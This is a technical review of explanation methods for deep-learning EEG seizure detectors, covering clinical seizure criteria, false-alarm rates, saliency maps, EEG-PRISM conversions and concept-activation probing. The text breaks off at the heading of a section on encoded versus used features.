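# Explaining deep-learning seizure detectors on EEG: what internal explanations offer clinicians beyond saliency maps

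## How seizures are read from EEG, and what a detector's explanation is for

Electroencephalography (EEG) is a method of recording the brain's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists use it to diagnose epilepsy, to locate the region where a patient's seizures begin and, in intensive care, to catch seizures that cause no visible convulsion. Such recordings can run for days, longer than anyone can sit and watch, so hospitals and makers of wearable devices use software to search them. A seizure detector labels short windows of EEG as seizure or not and joins the labels into alarms. (A seizure predictor, which warns before a seizure begins, is a different device.)

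Many recent detectors are neural networks, which learn the task from recordings that experts have labelled. What a network learns is spread across thousands or millions of numbers, and a neurologist cannot tell from them why it detected a seizure. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (Wang, Yuan and Jing, 2025) lists limited interpretability among the field's persisting problems. Researchers have offered several kinds of explanation in response. Judging them requires some knowledge of what a human reader looks for in an EEG and how a detector produces an alarm.

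### What the electrodes record

A standard scalp recording uses about twenty electrodes, placed according to the international 10–20 system. Each position has a letter for its region (F for frontal, C central, T temporal, P parietal, O occipital) and a number, odd on the left of the head and even on the right. A channel is one trace on the screen. It shows the voltage difference between two neighbouring electrodes, or between one electrode and the average of all of them. The same brain event can look quite different under the two schemes.

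Scalp EEG voltages are tiny, mostly 20 to 100 microvolts, and come from large populations of neurons in the nearby cortex whose potentials change together. According to *Seminar in Epileptology*, a teaching review by Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), 10 to 20 square centimetres of cortex must discharge together before the activity shows on the scalp, although sources of 2 to 4 square centimetres sometimes produce comparable potentials. A small or deep seizure can leave the scalp EEG unchanged, and neither a detector nor an explanation of the detector can recover activity that the electrodes did not pick up.

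EEG readers sort activity by frequency into delta (0.5 to 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and beta (above 13 Hz). A relaxed adult with closed eyes normally shows a smooth rhythm of about 8 to 12 Hz at the back of the head, which fades when the eyes open. No band is a sign of illness by itself. Large delta waves are normal in deep sleep, but the same waves across the whole head of an awake adult point to widespread brain dysfunction. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines and propofol raise beta activity. So a neurologist learns little from the explanation "the detector responded to delta" unless she knows whether the patient was asleep.

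### How a reader recognises a seizure

Between seizures, the EEG of a person with epilepsy often contains brief pointed waves that stand out from the background, called interictal (between-seizure) epileptiform discharges. They include spikes, which last 20 to 70 milliseconds, and sharp waves, which last 70 to 200 milliseconds. Many harmless waves are also pointed, so the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology recommends that a wave meet at least four of six criteria before a reader calls it epileptiform: it is pointed, differs in duration from the background, rises and falls at different speeds, is followed by a slow wave, disrupts the surrounding activity, and has a distribution over the scalp that a source in the brain could produce. Even a genuine discharge is evidence of a tendency to have seizures rather than of a seizure in progress, and Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues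 report that 1.74% of people without seizures have such discharges.

The seizure itself, the ictal pattern, takes longer and usually changes as it goes. The working definition comes from Hirsch, Fong and colleagues (2021), in *American Clinical Neurophysiology Society’s Standardized Critical Care EEG Terminology*. An electrographic seizure is either a run of epileptiform discharges that averages more than 2.5 per second for at least ten seconds, or any pattern that shows definite evolution and lasts at least ten seconds. The rate criterion suits absence seizures, in which a spike and a slow wave alternate about three times a second. Evolution covers most of the rest, and its definition is exact. The pattern must change at least twice in succession in one of three respects:

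- frequency, by at least 0.5 Hz each time and in the same direction, for example from 3 to 2 to 1.5 Hz;
- shape, to a new waveform each time;
- place, by spreading into or out of at least two electrode positions, for example from T7 to F7 and then to P7.

Each stage must last at least three cycles, and growth in voltage alone does not count. The ten-second minimum is a convention that Hirsch and colleagues call arbitrary, and they kept it after a nearly split vote.

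Seizures are harder to identify in intensive care because critically ill patients often show periodic discharges (similar waveforms that recur at nearly regular intervals with a gap between them) or rhythmic delta activity (a repeating slow wave without gaps). Both can last for hours. Some of these patterns lie on the ictal-interictal continuum, also called the ictal-interictal-injury continuum, meaning that they don't meet the definition of a seizure but there is a reasonable chance that they are reducing the patient's alertness or harming neurons. Periodic discharges qualify at more than 1 and up to 2.5 per second, or at 0.5 to 1 per second if they fluctuate or have extra features that make them look more like a seizure. Lateralised rhythmic delta activity can also qualify, but generalised rhythmic delta activity does not.

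The upper edge of that continuum is disputed. *Rethinking the electrographical boundaries of status epilepticus* objects that the 2.5 Hz threshold was validated on groups in which many patients already had epilepsy, whereas only 3 to 23% of critically ill patients with these patterns have a history of it. The paper also notes that discharges on one side of the brain at 1.5 Hz or less are still associated with a high probability of seizures. Evolution is not a reliable criterion either, because seizures in critically ill patients often do not evolve, as *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring* points out. An alarm over periodic discharges at 2 Hz is therefore not clearly right or wrong, and trained readers disagree about such cases.

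EEG also picks up artefacts, which are signals from outside the brain. *A Systematic Review of Techniques for Artifact Detection and Artifact Category Identification* sorts them by source: blinks and eye movements, the heart, muscles, body movement, faulty equipment and the 50 or 60 Hz hum of the mains. Chewing, for example, causes trouble because it rhythmically contracts the temporalis muscle, which lies directly under the temporal electrodes. Muscle artefact can also come from a real seizure. In a generalised tonic–clonic seizure, which involves whole-body convulsions, signals from the contracting muscles soon obscure the brain's rhythm on the trace.

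### From raw signal to alarm

A detector starts with the digitised voltages, typically a couple of hundred samples per second in each channel. Software filters out the slowest drifts and the mains hum, then cuts the recording into windows. In the systems that Wang and colleagues tabulate, windows last from one to 90 seconds, and the input may be the raw samples or a spectrogram, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. DeepSOZ, a detector by Shama and colleagues, uses one-second windows from 19 channels at 200 samples per second, or 3,800 numbers per window. The network gives each window a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold converts the score into a label. Lowering the threshold catches more seizures but also produces more false positives.

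Window length matters for explanation because it limits which criteria a network can apply. The shortest evolution in frequency that Hirsch and colleagues illustrate (three cycles each at 3 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1.5 Hz) takes four and a half seconds, and the whole pattern has to last ten seconds. A network that judges each two-second window alone cannot apply that criterion. It must respond to something else that tends to accompany seizures and is visible within two seconds, perhaps sharpness, rhythm or amplitude. Some designs also carry information from window to window, and these could in principle track evolution.

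The scores per window look better than they are. Ingolfsson, Benatti and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices*, give the conversion:

false positives per hour = (3600 / W) × (1 − Sp)

Here W is the window length in seconds and Sp is the specificity, the share of non-seizure windows that the detector labels correctly. A day contains 43,200 two-second windows, nearly all of them seizure-free, so a specificity of 99% leaves about 432 false positives a day, or 18 an hour. If the patient has one two-minute seizure that day and the detector labels 90% of its 60 windows correctly, there are 54 true positives and about 431 false ones, so only about one positive window in nine comes from the seizure. Ingolfsson and colleagues cite one false alarm a day as the most that users usually accept. To meet that limit, a detector that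 raised an alarm at every positive window would need a specificity of about 99.998%.

Joining is what closes most of the gap. *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection*, for instance, describes a system with half-second windows that overlap by half, and it declares a seizure only after ten consecutive positive windows, which together span 2.75 seconds. If errors fell at random, at 1% per window, ten in a row would essentially never happen. But errors do not fall at random. A patient who chews for twenty seconds can produce twenty seconds of false positives, and these pass straight through the joining rule. When Ingolfsson and colleagues placed an artefact detector in front of their seizure detector, the false positives fell from 22.9 to 1.0 an hour. (Their detector uses boosted decision trees and not a neural network, but the artefacts are the same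 for both.)

The false alarms that remain after joining are therefore those with a persistent cause. This is mildly encouraging, because an explanation could identify such a cause.

### What a missed seizure and a false alarm cost

Convulsions are easy to see at the bedside, but non-convulsive seizures, which lack prominent movement, may show only as confusion or a failure to wake, and sedation hides even these signs. *The Role of Electroencephalography in the Prognostication of Clinical Outcomes* reports non-convulsive seizures in 10 to 42% of critically ill children on continuous EEG. When they last long enough or recur often enough, they are called non-convulsive status epilepticus. According to *Neurological Complications in Intensive Care Units*, this may be the only cause that treatment could reverse when a patient fails to wake after doctors reduce sedation.

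The harm done by the seizures themselves is less clear. *Seizure prophylaxis in the neuroscience intensive care unit* cites a mortality of 33% with non-convulsive seizures, but patients who have them are usually gravely ill for other reasons, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the seizures. Hirsch and colleagues refer to a study of critically ill children in which the risk of neurological decline rose significantly once seizures took up more than 20% of the hour with the most seizure activity, which suggests that the amount of seizure activity matters. However, *Etiology and Mortality of Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus* notes that some studies have described the condition as benign and not needing aggressive treatment.

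False alarms make patients anxious and lead caregivers to respond needlessly, according to *Automatic Computer-Based Detection of Epileptic Seizures*, which treats a low false-alarm rate as essential if clinics are to accept a detector. False alarms do more harm when somebody believes them. A pattern on the continuum often leads to a trial of an intravenous antiseizure drug, and several of these drugs sedate, so a patient who was unconscious for some other reason may become more deeply unconscious. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues regard calling normal EEGs abnormal as a more common and more serious problem than missing epilepsy, because it often leads to harmful interventions that take years to undo. *Seizure prophylaxis in the neuroscience intensive care unit* describes a group of 208 emergency patients, 13.9% of whom doctors wrongly diagnosed with epileptic seizures. Both findings concern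 human diagnosis, but a clinician who trusts a detector's alarm too readily could make the same mistake.

### What an explanation is for

People ask for explanations of detectors with at least three purposes in mind, and the purposes pull in different directions.

A clinician checking a single alarm has the EEG in front of her and is trained to read it. An explanation is useful to her if it takes her to the right ten seconds and the right channels faster than looking at the trace alone would, or if it gives her grounds to dismiss the alarm. Sometimes a technician does this job. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* describes a trial in which a deep network searches recordings from an electrode under the skin, and technicians remove suspected false positives before the treating clinician reviews the data. In an earlier group of nine people, that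 network had produced 5.5 false positives a day.

A hospital, developer or regulator may want to vet a model before anyone uses it. They need to know how the network behaves across thousands of recordings, and above all whether it relies on shortcuts, which are cues such as muscle artefact or the recording site that go with the label in the training data but are not the medical sign itself. The explanation doesn't have to be ready in seconds, but it must accurately describe what the network does.

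Finally, researchers may hope to learn something about EEG itself. A network that outperforms textbook criteria may be using a pattern that no one has described. An explanation helps with this only if it can show something unfamiliar to experts.

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the network computes, and *plausible* if it looks right to an expert. Suppose a network has trained on many convulsive seizures. The EEG of such a seizure often starts with sharp rhythmic activity at 8 to 12 Hz, which muscle artefact then covers. Both go with the seizure label, so the network can reduce its errors by learning either one. Suppose it has learned the muscle artefact, but the explanation attached to an alarm reads "sharp rhythmic activity over both hemispheres". A neurologist looks at the trace, finds the rhythm and agrees, so the explanation is plausible. It is not faithful, because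 removing the muscle artefact from the recording would stop the alarm even with the rhythm still in place. She might well have thought an explanation that named the muscle artefact was wrong, but she could have learned from it that the network is liable to raise an alarm when a patient chews and to miss a non-convulsive seizure, in which the muscles hardly contract.

An explanation's plausibility helps very little in vetting a detector, and it can hinder discovery. It is most dangerous when a clinician is checking a single alarm, because a plausible explanation makes a false alarm more convincing.

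The usual explanation today is a saliency map, which scores each sample in each channel by how much it contributed to one output. A window in DeepSOZ's format gets 3,800 scores, which software overlays on the trace as colours. The map points to a time and a place, but it doesn't identify which property of the signal mattered there. In a convulsive seizure, the rhythm and the muscle artefact can occupy the same channels in the same seconds, so a patch of red over T7 could reflect either.

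Another family of methods examines the network's internal representation, the layers of intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers test whether the representation contains information about a clinically named property, such as 2 Hz periodicity or muscle artefact, and whether removing or altering that property changes the output. If this works, it gives an explanation in terms neurologists already use, and one that holds for many recordings. However, a representation can contain information that the network does not use to produce its output. Interpreting the representation also requires a second model, or at least further analysis, which can introduce its own errors.

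EEG foundation models have made the internals of seizure detectors more interesting. Developers pretrain these networks on large collections of unlabelled EEG, commonly by hiding parts of the signal and training the network to fill them in, then adapt them to tasks such as seizure detection. The network therefore learns most of what it represents before it is trained on any seizure labels. This may well include the patient's age, the state of sleep or the make of the amplifier, and a saliency map for one output does not list everything the network represents.

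Researchers have reached four conclusions about what clinicians should get. Some keep the saliency map but translate it into the terms of an EEG report, replacing coloured samples with bands, regions and waveforms. Others examine the internal representation of a trained network. They use probes (simple models that look for a named property), erase such a property, or use sparse autoencoders, which break the representation into a large dictionary of units that people can inspect one by one. A third group prefers to build the detector around prototypes, which are learned reference EEGs. The detector makes its decision by comparing each new recording with them, and a clinician can look at both. A fourth group thinks a detector needs evidence of how well it performs on patients like the one being treated, and that no explanation can replace that evidence.

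## The case for saliency maps translated into clinical terms

Saliency maps suit a neurologist responding to an alarm because they concern the single output she has to act on. A general account of what the network tends to encode will not settle whether she should give a drug in the next ten minutes. Saliency maps also need only the trained network and the recording, which matters because a hospital that has bought a detector can rarely retrain it. They can also reveal that a detector relies on a shortcut, as relevance propagation (one of the methods below) has done with eye movements.

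The usual complaint about saliency maps is that they score EEG samples, while clinicians think in frequency bands and brain regions. Defenders of the maps accept this but reply that one can convert the scores into those terms afterwards with a few lines of algebra. The conversion is exact for frequencies, but for brain regions it depends on a guess about where the activity came from, and this dependence matters a good deal.

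### Four ways to score a sample

Let G(x) be the network's seizure score for an EEG window x, and xⱼ one sample in one channel. The four common saliency methods all divide this score among the samples, but under different assumptions.

*Gradient times input* is the simplest:

Aⱼ = xⱼ × ∂G/∂xⱼ

The gradient ∂G/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the output changes when sample j changes slightly. Multiplying it by xⱼ applies that rate from the recorded value down to zero, which assumes that the output changes linearly between the recorded window and a flat one, and this is rarely true. For example, a network with one input x might have an output that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, even though the input produced the output.

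*Integrated gradients* repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b to the recorded window:

Aⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂xⱼ dt, with the gradient taken at b + t(x − b)

In the example, with b = 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the whole output. In general, the scores add up to G(x) − G(b), a property called completeness. The weak point is the baseline b, which developers usually set to a flat EEG on the assumption that it carries no evidence either way. In neurology, however, a flat trace suggests a disconnected electrode or a severely suppressed brain. The scores therefore explain how the output for this window differs from the output for a flat line, whereas the clinician would rather compare the window with the patient's ordinary background.

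*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. If unit k has relevance Rₖ, each unit j that feeds it receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k. The method assumes that relevance is conserved, so no layer creates or loses any, and that dividing it proportionally is fair. When the denominator is close to zero, the shares become very large, so practitioners add a small constant or switch to another rule. Users can choose different rules for different layers, and these choices affect the map. Rules for the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind most EEG foundation models, are still a research topic.

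*SHAP* borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The samples are the players:

Aⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of samples that leaves out j, n is the number of samples, and v(S) is the average output when the samples in S keep their recorded values and all the others take values from reference recordings. A sample's score is therefore its average effect on the output when samples are added in random order. With 3,800 samples, there are 2³⁷⁹⁹ such sets for each one, too many to compute directly. In practice, DeepLIFT compares every unit's activation with its activation on one reference input and passes the differences back through the network, and DeepSHAP averages the result over several references. All this assumes that the network's output is informative when the input mixes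 recordings, but a window that combines two patients' EEGs is unlike anything the network was trained on.

### The first maps for seizure detectors

An early, candid attempt came from Gabeff, Teijeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Epileptic Seizure Detection on EEG signals*. They trained three versions of a convolutional network on 1,212 seizures from 568 patients, using only four channels over the temporal lobes with a wearable device in mind. The best version detected 90% of the seizures in patients it had not trained on. They then used DeepLIFT to compute SHAP scores, with a flat EEG as the reference, and displayed the scores as red bands over the trace.

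The bands fell mostly on high-voltage spikes, much the same places a neurologist would have marked. Gabeff, Teijeiro and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of the same paper, add that these spikes recurred at a fairly steady rate.

In a second, less reassuring experiment, Gabeff and colleagues searched for the artificial signal that most strongly activated each filter in the network's first layer, then fed these signals to the whole network. One signal was a wave at about 8 Hz, at the lower edge of the normal resting rhythm. When the search started from noise of up to 10 microvolts, two of the networks gave the resulting wave seizure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.09. With noise of up to 100 microvolts, the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.90. Amplitude was the main feature leading to a seizure label, though it was neither necessary nor sufficient in every window. The clinical definition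 of evolution explicitly excludes growth in voltage alone. Gabeff and colleagues also acknowledge in their preprint that high amplitude might come from the patient's movements during the seizure. The red bands did not reveal this reliance on amplitude, because a band over a large spike could reflect either its size or its shape.

*XAI4EEG* (Raab, Theissler and Spiliopoulou, 2023) moved the explanation closer to clinical language. It combines deep learning with knowledge about the frequency bands, electrode locations and timing of seizures. It uses two deep networks, each with its own SHAP explainer, and displays the contributions in spectral and spatio-temporal terms. But the explanation is tied to this particular pair of networks, so a hospital can't simply attach it to a different detector.

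### Changing the units

EEG-PRISM removes that restriction. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, a preprint still under peer review, present it as a method for converting the scores of an existing detector. The derivation is short. Suppose that

x = Wz

where z holds the quantities a clinician prefers, such as the strength of each frequency, and W is a fixed matrix that turns them back into samples. The network's output is then also a function of z, namely G(Wz). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to zᵢ is

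Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ × ∂G/∂xⱼ

Gradient times input in the new units is zᵢ times this sum. Since ∂G/∂xⱼ is just Aⱼ/xⱼ, the new score Bᵢ follows from the old ones:

Bᵢ = zᵢ × Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ (Aⱼ / xⱼ)

The same formula holds for integrated gradients with a zero baseline, because W maps a straight path from zero in z onto a straight path from zero in x. For LRP, one treats x = Wz as an extra linear layer in front of the network and applies the proportional rule to it. Shama and colleagues credit this case to earlier work on "virtual inspection layers". DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP need the same rule with differences from the reference in place of raw values. In the gradient methods, the ratio Aⱼ/xⱼ is the gradient or its average, which software can store directly, so dividing by xⱼ isn't a problem even when the signal crosses zero many times a second. Summing Bᵢ over all i gives the sum of the Aⱼ, so the conversion preserves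 the total evidence.

A toy case makes clear why anyone would bother. Let there be two samples,

x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂

and let the network compute x₁ − x₂. For x = (3, 1) the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), so the sample scores are (3, −1). Solving for z gives z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, and the rule yields

B₁ = 2 × (3/3 + (−1)/1) = 0

B₂ = 1 × (3/3 − (−1)/1) = 2

If x₁ and x₂ are the voltages at two neighbouring electrodes, the sample map shows evidence for a seizure at the first and against it at the second. This describes the network poorly, because the network responds only to the difference between the two voltages. Adding 100 to both makes the description worse, since the sample scores become (103, −101) while the output is still 2 and the converted scores are still (0, 2). In this example, the conversion shows the network's dependence on the difference, which the sample map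 obscures.

For frequencies, W contains the sines and cosines of the Fourier transform. The transform is invertible, so each window has exactly one z. EEG-PRISM adds the scores for the sine and cosine parts of each frequency and averages over the channels.

Scoring brain regions is harder. A "forward" matrix, W, computed from a model of the head, gives the voltage that activity at each point in the brain would produce at each electrode. But Shama and colleagues score more than 5,500 sources, and one of their datasets has only 19 electrodes, so countless patterns of brain activity would produce the same EEG. To choose one, they use sLORETA, a standard method whose estimate reproduces the EEG only approximately.

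An example with one electrode and two sources shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the electrode records x = z₁ + z₂ = 2 and the network outputs x. The source activity (z₁, z₂) could be (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), and the scores would be the same pair of values. The network is identical in all three cases, so the differences between the maps come entirely from the source estimate. Shama and colleagues correctly prove that an error in the estimated sources produces at most a proportional error in the scores, but this offers limited reassurance when the source error may be large.

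### What EEG-PRISM recovered

Shama and colleagues tested the rule on five networks. They call all five foundation models, but only LaBraM, CBraMod and LUNA, whose pretrained versions they fine-tuned, fit the usual meaning of the term. They trained the other two, EEGNet and ABNet, from scratch. They applied four explainers to the networks (LRP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP), but found no stable software for running LRP on the three pretrained transformers.

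The first test used simulated EEG, so the true location and frequency range of the activity were known. Each of 400 five-second windows contained activity from one randomly placed source in one of four frequency ranges. All five networks classified the windows by frequency range almost perfectly. Shama and colleagues then checked whether the range with the most positive score was the true one. For location, they found the centre of mass of the top 5% of positively scored sources and checked which of five brain regions it fell in.

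| Explainer | Networks | Correct frequency range (chance 25%) | Correct region (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 2 | 100% | 61.3–65.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 94.2–99.3% | 64.8–69.2% |
| DeepLIFT | 5 | 94.0–99.5% | 63.8–68.0% |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 99.8–100% | 59.5–63.8% |

The abstract's headline spatial accuracy of 69.2% comes from the best single combination, LaBraM with integrated gradients. Standard deviations across the test folds ran from about 4 to 9 points, so the ranking of the explainers by spatial accuracy is not very reliable. The average distance from the true source was about 3 cm.

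These numbers are good, but they are weaker evidence about the networks than they seem. Every converted score is a product that includes the signal itself, zᵢ, as a factor. A simulated window whose source oscillates only between 8 and 12 Hz has very little activity in other ranges, so scores there will be small almost regardless of what the network does. The problem is worse for location, because the source was placed at random and its position gave the network no useful information. If the map still finds the source, that is probably due in large part to sLORETA. Shama and colleagues don't report how often sLORETA finds the right region without any network, or what the same pipeline produces from an untrained one. Either figure would help a lot in judging how much the trained network contributes.

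The test on real seizures used 124 patients from the Temple University Hospital corpus, all with seizures that began in one part of the brain. The networks classified two-second windows as seizure or non-seizure with 86 to 88% accuracy. Labelling every window seizure-free would give about 68%. Shama and colleagues used only integrated gradients to explain these outputs.

Delta and theta received the highest scores, and theta came first in three of the five networks. Gamma scored very low because a filter had already removed everything above 30 Hz. Clinical reports mentioned theta abnormalities in 43% of patients and delta in 35%, against 12% for alpha and 11% for beta. The scores agree with the reports, but the factor zᵢ would raise the scores for low frequencies anyway, because scalp EEG has most of its power there whatever the patient is doing. Comparing scores with reports patient by patient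 would be more persuasive than comparing averages.

To check location, they took the first 30 seconds of each seizure, found the region with the highest total score and compared it with the onset described in the clinical notes. The two matched about 50% of the time, averaged over the five networks. The paper gives no chance level. Guessing evenly among five regions would be right 20% of the time, but 45 of the 124 patients had a right posterior onset, so always answering "right posterior" would be right for 36% of them. The 50% result is better than chance, about 14 points above that 36%, though with 124 patients, sampling error alone is roughly nine points in either direction.

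The result is still interesting because the networks received no information about where seizures begin. Shama and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of supervised methods, citing the group's own DeepSOZ. However, central regions caused the most confusion, and some errors put the onset in the wrong hemisphere, which would be a serious mistake in surgical planning. A seizure also often produces its strongest scalp activity near its origin, so a map of plain signal power might locate the onset about as well.

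Two further results concern the method more than seizures. First, the scores were more concentrated after conversion. In LaBraM on the seizure data, the spread between the highest and lowest score, divided by the mean, rose from 4.2 for samples to 7.7 for sources and 215 for frequencies. A map with a few strong peaks is easier to read, though a signal with its power in a few frequencies would produce such peaks by itself. Second, Shama and colleagues applied EEG-PRISM to 177 people with and without autism. The best network, again LaBraM, classified 66% of them correctly. Delta scores were higher in correctly identified autistic participants, and alpha scores were higher in the comparison group. These differences were mostly over the temporal lobes. Shama and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory, which seems right given the network's accuracy.

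The results exclude false alarms, which are the cases where a clinician at the bedside most needs an explanation. The frequency analysis kept only seizure windows that the network had labelled correctly, and the onset analysis used only recorded seizures.

### Separating brain from muscle

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, make the opposite trade. EEG-PRISM accepts several explainers but only linear conversions. Their cross-domain saliency maps use integrated gradients alone, but allow any transform T that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse, including nonlinear ones and ones that produce complex numbers:

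Bᵢ = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[ ∂G(T⁻¹(z))/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − bᵢ) ] dt

T⁻¹ turns z back into a window that the network can process, b is now the baseline in the new units, and the gradient is again averaged along the straight path. The factor of 2 and the real part (Re) handle complex numbers, and for real numbers the formula reduces to ordinary integrated gradients. Kechris and colleagues show that, for the Fourier transform, their scores agree with those of virtual inspection layers, so the choice between the two approaches hardly matters in that case.

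They also checked the method on a network simple enough to understand completely, with one filter followed by a step that sets negative values to zero and an average over time. Given a pure wave of amplitude a at a frequency that the filter amplifies by a factor g, this network outputs ag/π. The frequency map assigns exactly ag/π to that frequency and zero to all others. An ordinary map of the same output highlights time points at regular intervals, and nobody could work out from it what the filter does.

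The seizure example is the best argument for this position. Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which separates the channels into an equal number of components that are as statistically independent as possible. They tested the approach on a transformer that detects seizures, using a recording from the public Siena database. One component contained most of the epileptic activity, an evolving pattern of spikes and slow waves at about 4.5 Hz, while components nine to nineteen contained muscle artefact. The epileptic component received by far the highest score and the artefact components received practically none, a distinction that a map over the electrodes could not have shown.

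They then tested the scores on the first window in each Siena recording that the network labelled a seizure. Keeping only the top component changed the seizure probability by 0.07 on average, against 0.44 for a component picked at random. Deleting the top component changed it by 0.18, against 0.01 for a random one. The top component was therefore nearly enough to reproduce the output by itself, but deleting it had only a modest effect, which suggests that the remaining components carried much of the same evidence. A clinician who saw one bright component might wrongly conclude that the alarm depended on it.

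ICA assumes that the sources are independent of one another and stationary, meaning that their statistical properties stay the same throughout. Seizures strain both assumptions, because an evolving seizure is by definition not stationary and, in a convulsion, the seizure causes the muscle activity. ICA also doesn't label the components, so someone has to judge whether each one is brain or muscle.

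More generally, Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice of transform will yield "clean-looking saliency maps that may be semantically misleading". Their own benchmark results varied widely with the transform. On a standard dataset called Epilepsy, they replaced the highest-scoring features with average values and measured how far the output moved. The figure was 0.14 for Fourier frequencies and 0.80 for the cepstrum, the inverse Fourier transform of the logarithm of the spectrum. The cepstrum had the highest figure, but neurologists do not read EEG in its units. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because removing part of a cepstrum is a different intervention from removing a frequency.

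### The pattern and the rule

A converted map marks a region, a frequency or a component, but a neurologist's criteria describe patterns, and patterns that she would treat differently can have the same marks. Periodic discharges at 2 per second lie on the ictal-interictal continuum, while a ten-second run of epileptiform discharges at 3 per second is a seizure. Both rates fall within the delta band, so a map that sums scores by band may look the same for both.

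Finer frequency resolution would separate those two, but it might still not show evolution. A seizure that slows from 3 to 2 to 1.5 Hz can light up the same three frequencies as a recording in which all three rhythms run together throughout, though only the seizure has evolved. A map that splits the scores by both time and frequency, which Kechris and colleagues also support, would show the slowing in the right order. It would not show that the order affected the network's output, because the network might have responded to each rhythm separately and raised the same alarm if they had come in a different order.

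The map does not show the network's rule even when only one feature affects the output. In the toy case, the network computed 2z₂, and the converted scores were (0, 2) at z₂ = 1. Integrated gradients would give the same scores for a network that computed 2z₂², or for one whose output jumps from 0 to 2 when z₂ passes 0.5, because completeness assigns the whole output to the only feature that affects it. At z₂ = 0.6, the three networks would output 1.2, 0.72 and 2. A clinician therefore cannot tell from the map, whatever its units, whether a slightly weaker discharge would also have set off the alarm.

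## The case for probing and erasing clinical features inside the network

A neurologist who calls a pattern a seizure can justify it with named features, such as discharges that come three times a second or a rhythm that slows as it spreads. Looking inside a detector lets researchers test it in terms of the same features. This works for any feature that can be named and either measured or illustrated with examples, including periodicity and evolution, which the converted saliency maps miss. The results mainly help hospitals vet a detector, because they describe its behaviour over thousands of windows rather than the reason for a single alarm.

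### Concept activation vectors

The older technique is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues devised for image classifiers in 2018. It has five steps.

1. Collect EEG windows that show the concept, for example periodic discharges, and a set of random windows for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary that the classifier draws and points towards the concept's side.
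3. Take a window x from the class of interest, here seizures, and compute how fast the seizure score rises as the activation moves along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the activation at that layer and h is the rest of the network.
4. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of seizure windows with S(x) above zero.
5. Repeat with many random sets and test whether the score differs from what chance would give.

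Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient at one seizure window is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the seizure score. If S is positive in 45 of 60 seizure windows, the TCAV score is 0.75. The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so a window with S = 0.004 counts as much as one with S = 0.4. A TCAV score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the seizure score in nearly all seizure windows, but the increases could be tiny.

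Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, brought the technique to EEG. They used BENDR, an early foundation model pretrained on recordings from Temple University Hospital. Despite the title, they left out BENDR's transformer and put a small classifier on its convolutional layers, then trained the result to label 60-second windows as seizure or not. The detector was weak, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on seizure and non-seizure windows) of 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5.

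Madsen and colleagues took five seizure concepts from recordings that experts had already labelled: periodic discharges on one side of the head, generalised periodic discharges, spike-and-wave, technical artefact and ordinary background. They used up to 40 examples of each concept and 50 random sets, and tested the concepts at five points in the network. Both kinds of periodic discharge pushed the network's output towards "seizure" at nearly all five points. Spike-and-wave did so only at the earliest point, the only one where background pushed the output significantly the other way. The effect of technical artefact was never significant, though it came close in the last layers.

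The result for periodic discharges would interest a neurologist because a network that counts them as evidence for a seizure may raise alarms over patterns on the ictal-interictal continuum. But a simpler interpretation is that the concept vector represents something closer to "very abnormal EEG" than to "periodic". The random windows came from resting recordings and from unannotated stretches of another dataset, whereas patients with periodic discharges are usually gravely ill, and their EEG is often slow throughout. A linear classifier will use any difference that separates the two sets. Comparison windows from equally ill patients without periodic discharges would have made the claim much stronger.

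Madsen and colleagues also built concepts that need no expert labels, each defined by a brain region and a frequency band, such as "alpha activity in the right motor cortex". They cut about 70 hours of resting EEG into four-second windows and estimated the power in 23 cortical areas of each hemisphere with eLORETA, a relative of the sLORETA method that EEG-PRISM uses. Within each band, they assigned each window to the area whose power differed most from its average in that recording.

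They tested these concepts on distinguishing left-fist from right-fist movements, not on detecting seizures. As expected from the anatomy, the alpha concept for the right sensory and motor cortex, which controls the left hand, pushed the prediction towards "left fist" at all five points, while the one for the primary visual cortex had no significant effect at any of them. Some of this agreement is due to the method, however, because the team chose the way of normalising power that best showed a left-right difference in the same movement dataset.

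### Encoded and used

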